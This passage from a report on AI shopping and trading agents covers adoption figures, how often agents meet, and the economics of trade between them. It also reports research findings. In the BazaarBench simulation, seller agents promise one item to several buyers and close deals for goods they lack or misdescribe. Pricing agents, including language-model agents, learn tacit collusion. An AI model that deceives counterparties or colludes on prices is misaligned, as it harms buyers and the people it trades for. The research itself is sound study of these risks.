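| Prescriptions | Start-ups for patients, states for start-ups | The patient, with the company's liability partly unclear | A doctor's approval of each Doctronic renewal and of Nolla's first 100 patients |
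| Military force | Armed forces, and suppliers for contracts | Soldiers and civilians | The decision to strike, by the Pentagon's account |

Liability has slowed delegation least in retail trading, because Robinhood's terms leave the losses with the customer. A broker that had to refund bad trades would probably require customer approval by default. Competition between brokers has encouraged delegation, although Schwab's refusal shows that a large firm can resist that pressure.

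Licensing has slowed delegation more in medicine. Utah waived its rules without consulting its medical licensing board and kept the programme going after the board protested. Even so, doctors were still approving Doctronic's renewals about nine months after the launch. The board's protest also had some effect. Nolla met the board before receiving permission, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees its reviews.

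In finance and medicine, agents have been given the most freedom where a mistake does limited damage, such as in decisions about money in a separate account or a face cream. The military could be different, because the case for autonomy is strongest in fast battles, where mistakes can kill people. Rivalry has already changed American military doctrine, purchasing and the treatment of suppliers. The rule that a person decides whether to strike has apparently survived, but the Pentagon has not published even its revised targeting doctrine, so outsiders largely have to rely on what it tells them.

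## How many agents are in use and how often they meet

Most figures on consumer agents also come from the companies that supply them, and the companies count different things. Suppose the driver installs an agent on her phone and her tablet, sets up one account, and asks about car insurance on two days in a month. The agent starts three helper agents to check several insurers at once, and she keeps her old policy. Depending on what a company counts, her use could be recorded as two downloads, one account, two days of use, four running agents or no purchases.

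### Downloads, accounts and daily users

Muse has the largest published numbers. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* cites the app-tracking company Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse was downloaded 10.9 million times between its launch on 8 September and Meta's quarterly results on 21 October. ChatGPT's app took 123 days to pass 10 million downloads, but the comparison favours Muse because ChatGPT's early users could use the website instead.

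A download doesn't always lead to an account. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by the day of the results (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is roughly 2.6 per cent of the two countries' population of about 380 million. Around a quarter of account holders use Muse on a given day (Asianet Newsable, *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*), or about 2.5 million people. The number of agents at work at any moment must be much lower. If each of those people's agents worked for half an hour a day, about 52,000 would be running at a time, on average.

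Zuckerberg said that people use Muse most often for shopping, followed by personal productivity, which includes connecting it to email and calendars. Reports differ on his spending figure. Asianet Newsable reports that more than a quarter of users make purchases averaging over $200, which could mean more than 2.5 million people. According to Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios*, he meant a quarter of the active users who buy things through Muse. If only 1 per cent of account holders had ever done that, a quarter of them would be 25,000 people. Cadena 3's version fits better with what shops have reported.

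Instinct is harder to measure because it has restricted access through invitations and a waiting list. The Argentine business site iProUP reports that 40 per cent of Instinct's customers add a payment card within three weeks of signing up. That is a high share for such a new product, but people who join a waiting list for an agent are probably keener than most to use one.

### People who run several agents

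A count of users also doesn't show how many agents each user runs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied this in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), using data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. All six authors work for OpenAI, two of them as contractors.

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between the start of January and the start of June 2026. Among people with personal accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1 per cent had used Codex, but they used it so heavily that it produced 16.5 per cent of the text the two products generated for personal accounts. The share of users who had used Codex was 17.3 per cent for company accounts and close to 100 per cent for OpenAI's own staff.

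Johnston and colleagues measured the most agents each person ran at once in the week before 11 June, counting two agents as simultaneous if their work in separate threads overlapped by at least 30 seconds. About 64 per cent of individual users and 67 per cent of company users never ran two at once, and most of the rest ran no more than two. At OpenAI, only 10.7 per cent of staff kept to one agent, and 28.6 per cent reached five or more.

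A weekly peak makes parallel work look more common than it is, because someone who ran five agents for a minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week. Working time is a better measure. The median OpenAI employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those of the top 1 per cent had recently been working about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff can use Codex, so people who pay for an agent's time may never come close to this.

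Some agents also start other agents. In Codex, the main agent starts a sub-agent by sending it a message describing a job, according to *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026). The sub-agent works on the same files as the main agent, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. Codex uses sub-agents only if its instructions enable them. A company could truthfully count each sub-agent as an agent, but they all work for the same person. They can interfere with one another, for example by editing the same file, without any of them dealing with an agent that represents somebody else.

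It is unclear which products to count as agents. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3 per cent of exchanges in Codex used an outside tool such as a web browser, compared with 21.9 per cent in ChatGPT. But ChatGPT has so many more users that it might account for more agents than Codex if we count by what the software does rather than what its maker calls it.

### What shops have seen

Companies that sell rides, meals and holidays have seen little business from agents. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. That week was slightly busier than an average week in the third quarter, when Uber (2026) reported 4,061 million trips, or about 312 million a week.

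DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said on 29 October that agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total". The agents include Muse, Instinct and a smaller one called Fo, according to etailment's *DoorDash* (2026). DoorDash handled 993 million orders in the third quarter (*DoorDash Aktie*, 2026), or nearly 11 million a day. If "several hundred" means 500 and all of them came after Muse's launch, agents have placed about one in a million DoorDash orders since then.

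Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and Chesky called the number that come through Muse and Instinct "very non-material". Shopify has seen a little more activity. According to Rzeczpospolita, its president, Harley Finkelstein, told The Canadian Press that the company first saw agents complete purchases, as well as recommend products, in the third quarter. He said the volume was small but growing.

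| What was counted | Figure | Date in 2026 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse downloads | 10.9 million | 8 September to 21 October | Sensor Tower, in The Daily Upside |
| Muse accounts, US and Canada | Over 10 million | 21 October | Meta, in Veiga |
| Muse users on a given day | About 25% of accounts | 21 October | Meta, in Asianet Newsable |
| Purchases through Instinct | About $1 billion a year | Autumn | Instinct's founder |
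| Uber rides booked by agents | 4 | Week of Halloween | Uber, in Osmonbekov |
| Uber Eats orders placed by agents | 500 | Week of Halloween | Uber, in Osmonbekov |
| DoorDash orders placed by agents | Several hundred in total | 29 October | DoorDash, in Osmonbekov |
| Airbnb bookings made by agents | "Very non-material" | 5 November | Airbnb, in Osmonbekov |
| Shopify purchases made by agents | Small but growing | Third quarter | Shopify, in Rzeczpospolita |

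Shops can count only the agents they recognise. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, so Uber may have counted some of Muse's orders as placed by hand. But even if agents placed a hundred times as many orders as Uber counted, they would account for only 0.016 per cent of that week's orders.

The figures also leave out the companies' own AI. DoorDash lets customers order by text message, and Amazon says that more than 400 million people used its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the past 12 months. A shop's assistant isn't a personal agent, because it works for the shop as well as the customer, but a personal agent could end up making a deal with one.

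### How many people would let an agent pay

Surveys find that most people don't want to let AI make purchases for them. In May, a Harris Poll for Visa found that 23 per cent of American consumers trusted generative AI enough to let it handle payments for them. In a study by the travel company Expedia, 53 per cent of travellers were happy to use AI's suggestions when planning a trip, but only 8 per cent would feel comfortable letting it complete the transaction. McKinsey and the travel publication Skift found that 2 per cent were ready to give an agent full control over bookings.

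Rzeczpospolita reports these results without sample sizes, and two of the sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Visa has products for shopping by agents, and Expedia would presumably like travellers to keep booking on its own sites. The results differ partly because the questions gave the AI different amounts of authority, from handling a payment to managing every booking. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research with a similar pattern. People were comfortable taking advice from AI, but most weren't ready to let an agent control their money.

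Distrust alone can't explain the low sales. Two per cent of Uber's orders would be more than six million a week, but agents placed 504. Many people who would trust an agent presumably don't have one yet, or use theirs for other things.

### Why heavy use can mean few orders

Uber's 215 million monthly customers place an average of about 1.5 orders a week each. If a third of Muse's 2.5 million daily users are also Uber customers, they would normally place about 1.25 million orders a week. Agents placed one order for every 2,500 of those, so by this rough estimate nearly all of these people must still be ordering by hand.

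They have little reason to do otherwise, since ordering in the app takes about a minute. Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, told Osmonbekov that technology companies' agents often overcomplicate simple things. A person can use Muse every day to sort her email without ever asking it for a taxi. She might also have it compare televisions for an hour and then buy one herself. Meta would count her as an active user, but the shop would record an ordinary sale.

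Agents may also make fewer but larger purchases. Instinct's claimed $1 billion a year comes to $2.7 million a day, which would be about 14,000 purchases if each averaged $200, compared with DoorDash's 11 million orders. Half the money goes on travel, where one flight can cost as much as 20 dinners. The founder's claim and the delivery companies' figures could therefore both be accurate.

### How contact grows

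Agent-to-agent contact needs an agent on both sides, so it starts out much rarer than agents themselves.

Let p be the share of consumers who use agents and b the share of businesses that do. If consumers and businesses meet at random, the chance that the consumer in a given contact has an agent is p. The chance that the business also has one is b, whoever the customer is. Agents therefore represent both sides in

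p × b

of all contacts. Exactly one side has an agent in p(1 − b) + b(1 − p) of them. The table shows what happens when the two shares are equal.

| Share of each side with agents | Neither side | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.09% | 5.82% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% |

When adoption rises tenfold on both sides, from 3 to 30 per cent, contact between agents rises a hundredfold, from 0.09 to 9 per cent. Contact can therefore be negligible for years and then become common fairly quickly. If only consumer adoption rises and b stays at 3 per cent, contact rises tenfold, to 0.9 per cent.

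In this formula, p should be the share of dealings that people hand to agents. It would be 2.6 per cent in North America if estimated from accounts, but less than two in a million if estimated from Uber's orders. Even if every restaurant on Uber Eats had an agent, fewer than two orders in a million would involve agents on both sides.

But agents can also create contacts that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The driver might ask three insurers for a quote, while her agent might ask thirty. If an agent makes m times as many contacts as a person does, the share of contacts with agents on both sides becomes

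b × mp ÷ (1 − p + mp)

With 3 per cent adoption on each side and m at 10, this is 0.71 per cent, about eight times the simple estimate. How often agents meet therefore depends on how busy they are as well as how many people have one.

People sometimes estimate contact by counting possible pairs instead. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 10 million Muse accounts alone would give 50 trillion. Almost none of these pairs will ever have anything to do with each other. If everyone in the United States and Canada dealt with five others a day, chosen at random, and people with Muse left all their dealings to it, two agents would meet about 650,000 times a day. (That is 10 million agents with five contacts each, of which 2.6 per cent are with another agent, divided by two because each meeting involves two of them.)

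Both counts roughly quadruple when the number of agents doubles, so the number of pairs gives a fair idea of how fast contact grows at first, but it exaggerates the amount, here by a factor of nearly 80 million. The pair count works better in a small group where everyone deals with everyone else. If six people in an office have agents that can all edit the same calendar, 15 pairs of agents could clash, and with 12 agents there would be 66.

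### Whether more agents are meeting

Hammond and colleagues' third premise is that agents will interact more as people deploy them more widely. Evidence from organisations in 2026 gives this only limited support. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and start-ups how they used agents. They concluded that organisations had several agents each but rarely connected them on purpose.

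Most of the agents they heard about fell into two groups. Some helped staff with work that a person or a program could check, such as code or research. Others dealt with customers or their documents under strict limits, for example by using a handbook to answer questions. Some customer-facing systems contained several agents, but one usually passed the whole case to another and stopped, so only one was active at a time.

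Coding agents were an exception, since they already split up jobs among sub-agents. Reid and colleagues also note that agents working for different people in the same organisation may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or code. If two colleagues each ask an agent to find time for a meeting, the agents could keep moving each other's appointments even though nobody had connected them, and a count of planned connections would not include such encounters.

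Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations have agreed on common rules for their agents, or agents meet on the open internet with no authority over them all. Nearly all the planned coordination they found was inside single organisations. The p × b formula is about the other two settings, where a driver's agent might deal with an insurer's.

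The finding is an informed impression rather than a survey result. The report's acknowledgements list ten people consulted on industry practice, and it came out a month before Muse. It doesn't directly analyse contact between two consumers' agents, but it does report that consumers' agents were starting to use companies' customer services. Contact between personal agents and businesses' agents will probably become common there first, because a company that puts an agent on its help desk can meet customers' agents without planning to.

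Businesses' overall adoption of agents is a poor guide to b, which includes only agents that deal with customers or suppliers. McKinsey's figure of 40 per cent, for example, presumably includes many organisations whose agents only write code or reports for staff.

Blocked access lowers the effective value of b further. If 30 per cent of consumers and 30 per cent of businesses have agents, but half of those businesses turn other people's agents away, contact between agents falls from 9 to 4.5 per cent. iProUP reports that several restaurant chains, rather than blocking agents, let them book tables after agreeing on safeguards that stop them from making several reservations at once and cancelling the spare ones. Consumers may also use their agents mostly at shops that accept them, such as Walmart. If those shops use agents too, contact will exceed the estimate based on random meetings.

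The cost of computing limits p. Zuckerberg called it the biggest constraint on offering Muse around the world, according to The Daily Upside. Meta wants to cut the cost of running Muse to less than a tenth within a year and to build enough capacity for more than a billion people over the next few years. Going from 10 million accounts to a billion is a hundredfold increase, so even with a tenfold cut in cost, Meta would need ten times as much computing as it uses for Muse now, and more if people gave their agents longer jobs. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that Meta plans to start earning money from Muse sooner than it usually does with a new product, because Muse costs more to run.

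Despite these limits, the premise may still come true later. Costs are falling, some large shops welcome agents, and suppliers have begun to plan for contact between agents. Zuckerberg told analysts that he wants a "Muse network", which he expects to become more valuable as more people and businesses join. Cadena 3 reports that he compared today's Muse to a single-player game and wants people's Muses to work together.

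Agents could also meet less often if suppliers let them deal only with other agents from the same supplier. If 30 per cent of people had agents, split equally among three such suppliers, two people meeting at random would have compatible agents 3 × 10% × 10% = 3 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if all the agents could deal with one another.

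## What changes when agents trade with each other

Agents rarely dealt with one another in 2026, so most evidence on trade between them comes from theory and simulations. Economists who expect this trade to go well start from transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market on top of the price. For the driver, these are the time she spends looking for insurers, haggling, reading the contract and making sure the insurer keeps to it. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs shape how people organise business. A firm may employ an accountant, for example, because finding and bargaining with a new one every month would cost more.

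Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could do most of this work at very little cost. One of the five authors works for Amazon, which has an interest in how shopping agents develop, though the paper gives only the authors' personal views.

### Cheaper search, bargaining and contracts

Suppose insurers would charge the driver anything from $700 to $900 for the same cover, with every price in between equally likely. The lowest of n quotes, in dollars, then averages

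700 + 200 ÷ (n + 1)

If each quote takes her 10 minutes, worth $5, she should stop after five, because a sixth would lower the best price by only $4.76 on average. The best of the five will average $733. An agent that can get a quote for 5 cents should collect 62, and the best of those will average $703. After search costs, the agent saves her $52.

Agents could also change bargaining. People often settle because they want to stop haggling, but an agent uses computing power rather than its principal's time. It can haggle with many sellers at once and start very early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that begins negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Agents may also choose better contracts. Many people sign phone contracts that don't fit how much they call, and phone companies profit from the mismatch. The companies would lose that profit if agents correctly predicted their principals'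 calls.

Cheap agents might also make it practical to run markets in ways that economists understand but rarely get to use. The main example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a rental market, tenants first rank the flats and landlords rank the tenants. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a flat by the park to one by the station, so both apply for the park flat. Its landlord prefers Ben, holds his application without accepting it yet, and turns Ana down. Ana then applies for the station flat, whose landlord holds her application because there is no better one. When nobody has another application to make, the landlords accept the applicants they are holding. No tenant and landlord would then both prefer each other to the matches they got, and tenants gain nothing by lying about their preferences.

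Landlords in such a market wait until every application is in, so an agent that answers listings within seconds would have no advantage. The method could end the race between the two flat-hunters who each bought an agent to be faster.

American hospitals have long hired junior doctors through a matching system in which both sides rank each other. The doctors mostly rank only the places where they have had an interview, but a flat-hunter might have to rank thousands of homes. Shahidi and colleagues think her agent could infer her ranking from what she says and does, for instance by noticing that she keeps choosing bright homes near parks. Using this kind of matching for flats and ordinary jobs is still a proposal. They also propose that both sides in a job interview commit their agents in advance to asking every question the law allows. An applicant could then find out about maternity leave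 without suggesting to the employer that she plans to have a child.

### Congestion and hidden prices

Shahidi and colleagues also expect problems such as congestion. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for a flat and there are 1,000 flats. Without agents, each person sends 5 enquiries, so the average landlord gets 5 and spends half an hour on them, at six minutes each. If everyone has an agent that sends 50, the average landlord gets 50 and needs five hours. Landlords spend an extra 4,500 hours in total, but no more people find a home. If all 1,000 agents enquire about the same attractive flat, its landlord needs 100 hours.

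Landlords would presumably no longer read every enquiry. If each receives 50 and reads 10 at random, a person whose agent sends 50 enquiries can expect 10 to be read, while someone who sends 5 by hand can expect only one. Everyone therefore has to send 50, although they would all be just as well off if everyone sent 5.

A landlord could also use an agent to read 50 enquiries for a few cents. This would save time, but it wouldn't recover the information lost when people send more enquiries. When each person sent only 5, a landlord could infer from an enquiry that the flat was among the sender's favourites, but an enquiry is much weaker evidence of that when each person sends 50.

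Charging for enquiries would restore some of that information. At $1 each, 50 enquiries would cost $50, so most people would drop the flats they barely wanted. The fee would be hardest on people with little money, though. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge when software reads their pages. A limit of 5 enquiries per person would treat rich and poor alike, but it would fail if one person could open ten accounts. Shahidi and colleagues therefore discuss ways to prove that each account belongs to a different human, such as the World Foundation's iris scans.

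The other problem is price obfuscation, in which sellers make prices hard to compare. Suppose one insurer quotes $800 for everything. Another quotes $720, then adds $60 for monthly payments and $70 for breakdown cover, for a total of $850. An agent that compares only the initial quotes would pick the second insurer, and the driver would pay $50 more.

A better agent would ask for the full price. The insurer could respond by demanding answers to dozens of questions before revealing that price. If this raised the agent's cost per quote from 5 cents to $2, the agent should stop after nine quotes, and the lowest would average $720. The driver would lose more than half of the $30 her agent had taken off the price.

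Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet made search easier, though many economists had expected them to disappear. Shahidi and colleagues note that easier search can even raise prices when products differ, because buyers find the one that suits them and become less willing to switch. They leave open whether consumers will gain overall.

### Simulated markets

The $52 saving depends on the agent picking the best of its 62 quotes. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents choose, using a simulated market built at Microsoft with AI agents on both sides. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, send messages and pay, while a business's agent answered questions and made offers.

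One customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas from a place with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers valued a fully satisfactory order at twice the average price of the items. If the dish cost $11 on average, the right order was worth $22 to the customer, so she gained $12 if she paid $10 for it. If she spent the $10 at a restaurant without live music, the order was worth nothing and she lost the $10.

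When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. When the commercial models had to search for themselves, they still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but not the amenities, so they gained something by asking questions.

Customers gained less when their agents had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they were shown, while Gemini contacted all of them without getting better results.

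All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. An agent that collected the driver's 62 quotes and took the first would pay $800 on average, more than she would after ringing five insurers herself. Businesses would have reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food or lower prices. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist the nudges that work on people, but this preference for speed is a new weakness that sellers can exploit. It may not last, since a supplier could tell its agent to wait for several offers before choosing.

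In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied honesty in newer models. They built three second-hand markets of 100 agents each, using goods and prices from eBay, and ran them on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini for 30 simulated days. They then copied the markets and had one of five models take over 20 of the agents for another week. They gave these agents ordinary instructions, targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders.

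Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Deadlines raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more double promises. Of the deals the tested sellers agreed to under ordinary instructions, 15.4 per cent went through even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. Orders to exploit others raised this share to 33.4 per cent, and to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent a week, mostly from goods the sellers never had.

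A platform could easily prevent most double promises by reserving an item when a seller accepts an offer, which the simulated platform didn't do. Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so chance may explain some differences between models. They also didn't test whether newer models still prefer the first offer.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such simulations. In its case study, a safety rule seemed to greatly improve a simulated market, but most of the effect depended on the software around the models. Changing the sellers' incentives also did not consistently raise or lower their profits, so the simulated sellers may not have been pursuing profit as assumed.

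PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the goods in Anthropic's office market were real, including lab-grown rubies and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and that 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for a similar service. But colleagues who see each other at work have more reason than strangers to deliver the goods they promise.

### Collusion without an agreement

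Sellers' agents can also harm buyers without lying. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each uses a program that learns by trial and error which prices earn the most over time. If both charge a high price, each makes $100 a day. If one undercuts the other, it makes $180 and the other makes nothing. If both charge a low price, each makes $20. The programs can learn to keep prices high.

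1. Station A's program tries a lower price for a day and makes $180.
2. Station B's program has lost its customers, so it cuts its price too, because $20 a day is better than nothing.
3. Both stations make $20 a day for five days, until the programs return to the high price.
4. A's program has made $280 in six days, when it would have made $600 by leaving the price alone. It learns not to undercut.

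B's program learns to do the same. Nobody told the programs to collude, and the only information they exchanged was prices that any passing driver can see. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between rivals, so a regulator might find no agreement to punish.

The threat works only if B responds quickly. If B took six days to react, A would make $1,080 in that time instead of $600, and undercutting would be profitable. Programs that check rivals' prices every few minutes therefore make high prices easier to sustain.

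In simulations published in 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. In 2024 Assad and colleagues linked pricing algorithms to higher prices at German petrol stations. Fish and colleagues have also found collusion among language-model agents in experiments. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews this evidence and adds another possible cause of high prices. Some programs may stop experimenting too early to discover that a lower price would earn more. Making them experiment for longer could fix that, but it wouldn't help against programs that have learned to punish price cuts.

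### When some sellers set prices by hand

Few markets consist entirely of AI sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyzes mathematically what happens when one seller stops using an agent. In the model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to produce. Each round, every seller sets a price between 0 and 1, and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers. The AI sellers follow long-run strategies that none of them could improve on alone, which can include threats that keep the price at 1. The seller who sets prices by hand learns from experience and, over time, earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned.

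Suppose ten AI sellers hold the price at 1. Together they earn 1 per round, so the lowest earner gets at most 0.1. That seller would have switched to pricing by hand if it paid better, so pricing by hand must also earn at most 0.1. This limits what the other nine can charge. If their lowest price were above 0.5 more than 20 per cent of the time, the tenth seller could charge 0.5 in every round and earn more than 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The same reasoning limits how often their lowest price can exceed any other level. Adding up these limits gives the highest average price that can survive if the lowest earner switches:

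(1 + ln N) ÷ N

| Number of sellers | Highest average price after one switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

These are upper limits. If the AI sellers had threatened to charge nothing after any price cut, the price would have fallen to zero. In large markets, a switch by any seller earning the median or less has a similar effect.

When M sellers set their prices by hand, the average price is at most M ÷ e^(M − 1), regardless of who those sellers are or what the AI sellers do. This limit is 0.74 for two such sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. A few independent sellers can therefore protect customers even when many AI agents collude.

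This protection can fail if the highest earner switches. The price can then stay close to 1, because the others may have aimed their threats mainly at one another. The price can also stay close to 1, however many sellers there are, if the AI sellers notice the switch and work out new strategies. They no longer have to carry out their old threats, and can let the human seller earn well while the price stays high. Hammond and colleagues predict that adaptive agents will win out over ones that don't adapt. If they are right, a single human competitor may be little help to customers.

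Real markets also differ from the model because insurers sell different policies and many customers don't pick the cheapest. Shopping agents could bring a market closer to the model by immediately switching to the lowest price. Collina and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, but it mentions laboratory experiments that partly support its result. In some, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, but in another, markets with both human and algorithmic sellers had lower prices than all-human ones.

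### Traders who are not the people they serve

The usual case for markets depends on buyers knowing what they want. Hadfield and Koh ask what happens to that case when agents do the buying and misread the people they buy for. Those people may get the wrong thing, and prices may stop reflecting what people want, which affects everyone.

Suppose 1,000 people buy headphones, and half of them prefer each of two brands. If agents get 10 per cent of orders wrong in both directions, the mistakes cancel out and each brand still sells 500. If agents instead make mistakes only for people who prefer the second brand, and get 10 per cent of those orders wrong, the first brand sells 550 and the second 450. The first brand can then raise its price, although people like it no more than before. Hadfield and Koh say that mistakes don't affect prices if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and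 average out. Agents built on the same model may make the same errors, which would not average out. Mistakes can also help buyers. In one economic model that Hadfield and Koh cite, agents' errors save buyers more through lower prices than the errors cost them.

People can choose how stubbornly their agents bargain. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a car and its owner would accept $8,000, so a sale would create $2,000 of value. Each tells an agent to refuse any deal that gives its principal less than $1,200 of that value. The buyer's agent won't pay more than $8,800 and the owner's won't take less than $9,200, so there is no sale and the $2,000 is lost. A stubborn human negotiator might relent, but an agent can hold to its instructions. Researchers have tested how language models bargain, but Hadfield and Koh describe people competing to make their agents more stubborn as a possibility,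 not as something anyone has observed.

Another concern is that a supplier that sold pricing agents to every insurer could design them to keep prices high together, and each insurer would have a reason to buy one.

Their last group of questions concerns law. Courts and credit agencies need to know who people are, and no comparable register existed for agents when they wrote in December 2025. One option is to make a registered person or company answer for everything an agent does, though the law seldom holds people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Another is to treat an agent as a legal person, like a company, with its own money that a court could seize.

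Somebody would have to decide how long an agent's bad record should last. A blacklist could punish an agent forever for one accident, while an agent that could erase its record would have little reason to behave. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law or finance might need licences, much as people do. These are ideas for research, and the paper doesn't settle on one.

### Proposals for steering agent markets

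In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind recommend building agent markets deliberately. They expect that, without planning, agents will trade in the ordinary economy, where their failures can spread to everyone. They propose a "sandbox economy", a set of markets for agents with controlled links to the rest of the economy. A separate currency for agents could provide some of the insulation, but the insulation would have to be partial because a market with no links to people would be useless to them.

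One proposal is to give every user the same amount of this currency. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits and want the same holiday flat. Ben's agent pays Ana's agent 30 credits to give up the flat. When both later want the same concert tickets, Ana has 130 credits and Ben has 70. With ordinary money, a richer Ben could outbid her both times. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share.

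Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other arrangement. The first limitation matters because people with weaker agents got worse deals in bargaining experiments.

Researchers have tried auctions among AI models, but without equal budgets. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) reports a simulated auction among 110 models on an existing set of prompts, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If all models bid the same fraction of a prompt's true value to them, the one that values it most still wins. For example, if a prompt is worth 10 to one model and 8 to another, and both bid 80 per cent of that, the first wins with a bid of 8. If the first instead bids 7 and the second 7.5, the second wins and 2 units of value are lost. This kind of test can measure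 lost value, but not whether equal budgets would make the outcome fair to people.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "mission economies", in which markets reward agents for progress towards a public goal. They concede that similar programmes without agents have yet to succeed in many areas. Agents might be easier to coordinate than people, but somebody would still have to choose the goal and measure progress without rewarding agents for faking it. The researchers recommend starting small, for instance with a university campus's energy supply.

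A marketplace could help strangers' agents trust each other by issuing digitally signed certificates of an agent's past deals, which other agents could check. The technology exists, as do schemes for proving that an account belongs to a unique person, but requiring either for trade between agents is still a proposal. Certificates would stop a seller from inventing two hundred five-star reviews, a kind of false claim that Wang and colleagues looked for. They would help less when the seller doesn't have the goods. In BazaarBench, the platform recorded a deal as complete once both agents had confirmed it, so a seller who never had the item could still get a certificate based on that record.

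Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of supervision. Software would watch trades and flag suspicious ones, a second automated system could freeze an account or payment while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Claude Code's automatic check already blocks dangerous actions in a similar way, but it watches only one user's agent at a time. A market supervisor would also have to recognise harm that no single action reveals. When two petrol stations hold their prices high, for example, each price looks normal, and the evidence is in how each station's pricing program responds when the other tries to cut its price.

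## What happens when many agents act alike

Agents can also cause harm without colluding or even interacting, if many of them do the same thing at once.

Suppose the main road to a station always takes 20 minutes, and a side street takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars on it. An agent that sends one driver down the side street saves her nearly 10 minutes. If 1,000 agents do this at once, the side street takes 30 minutes. Each agent made a sensible choice given what it knew, but every driver would have been better off on the main road.

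### Why agents make the same choice

Most agents run on a small number of models. Robinhood's ready-made trading agents, for example, all use models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react similarly to news. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said a flaw shared by several systems, or manipulated data, could then disrupt markets more widely. He added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

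A shared model can be dangerous even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers with agents, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a harmless headline as a sign that the bank is failing. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about 100 customers leave, and the bank copes easily. If they all run on one model and all read the headline the same way, usually nobody leaves, but one time in a hundred all 10,000 do. The average number of departures is the same in both cases.

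Agents on different models can still act alike if they use the same information. If a million agents read the same table of interest rates and each sent $10,000 to the account with the highest rate, the bank offering it would receive $10 billion. That would increase deposits by about a fifth even at SoFi, one of the larger online banks. SoFi held $46.8 billion in deposits at the end of June, according to Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty*.

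Similar goals have the same effect. People want different headphones, but almost everyone wants to earn more interest. According to InvestmentNews, Barr warned in February 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies, including market manipulation. But agents with different goals could steady a market, for instance if some bought what others were selling. Governor Lisa Cook said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025) that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

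### How agents could drain a bank's deposits

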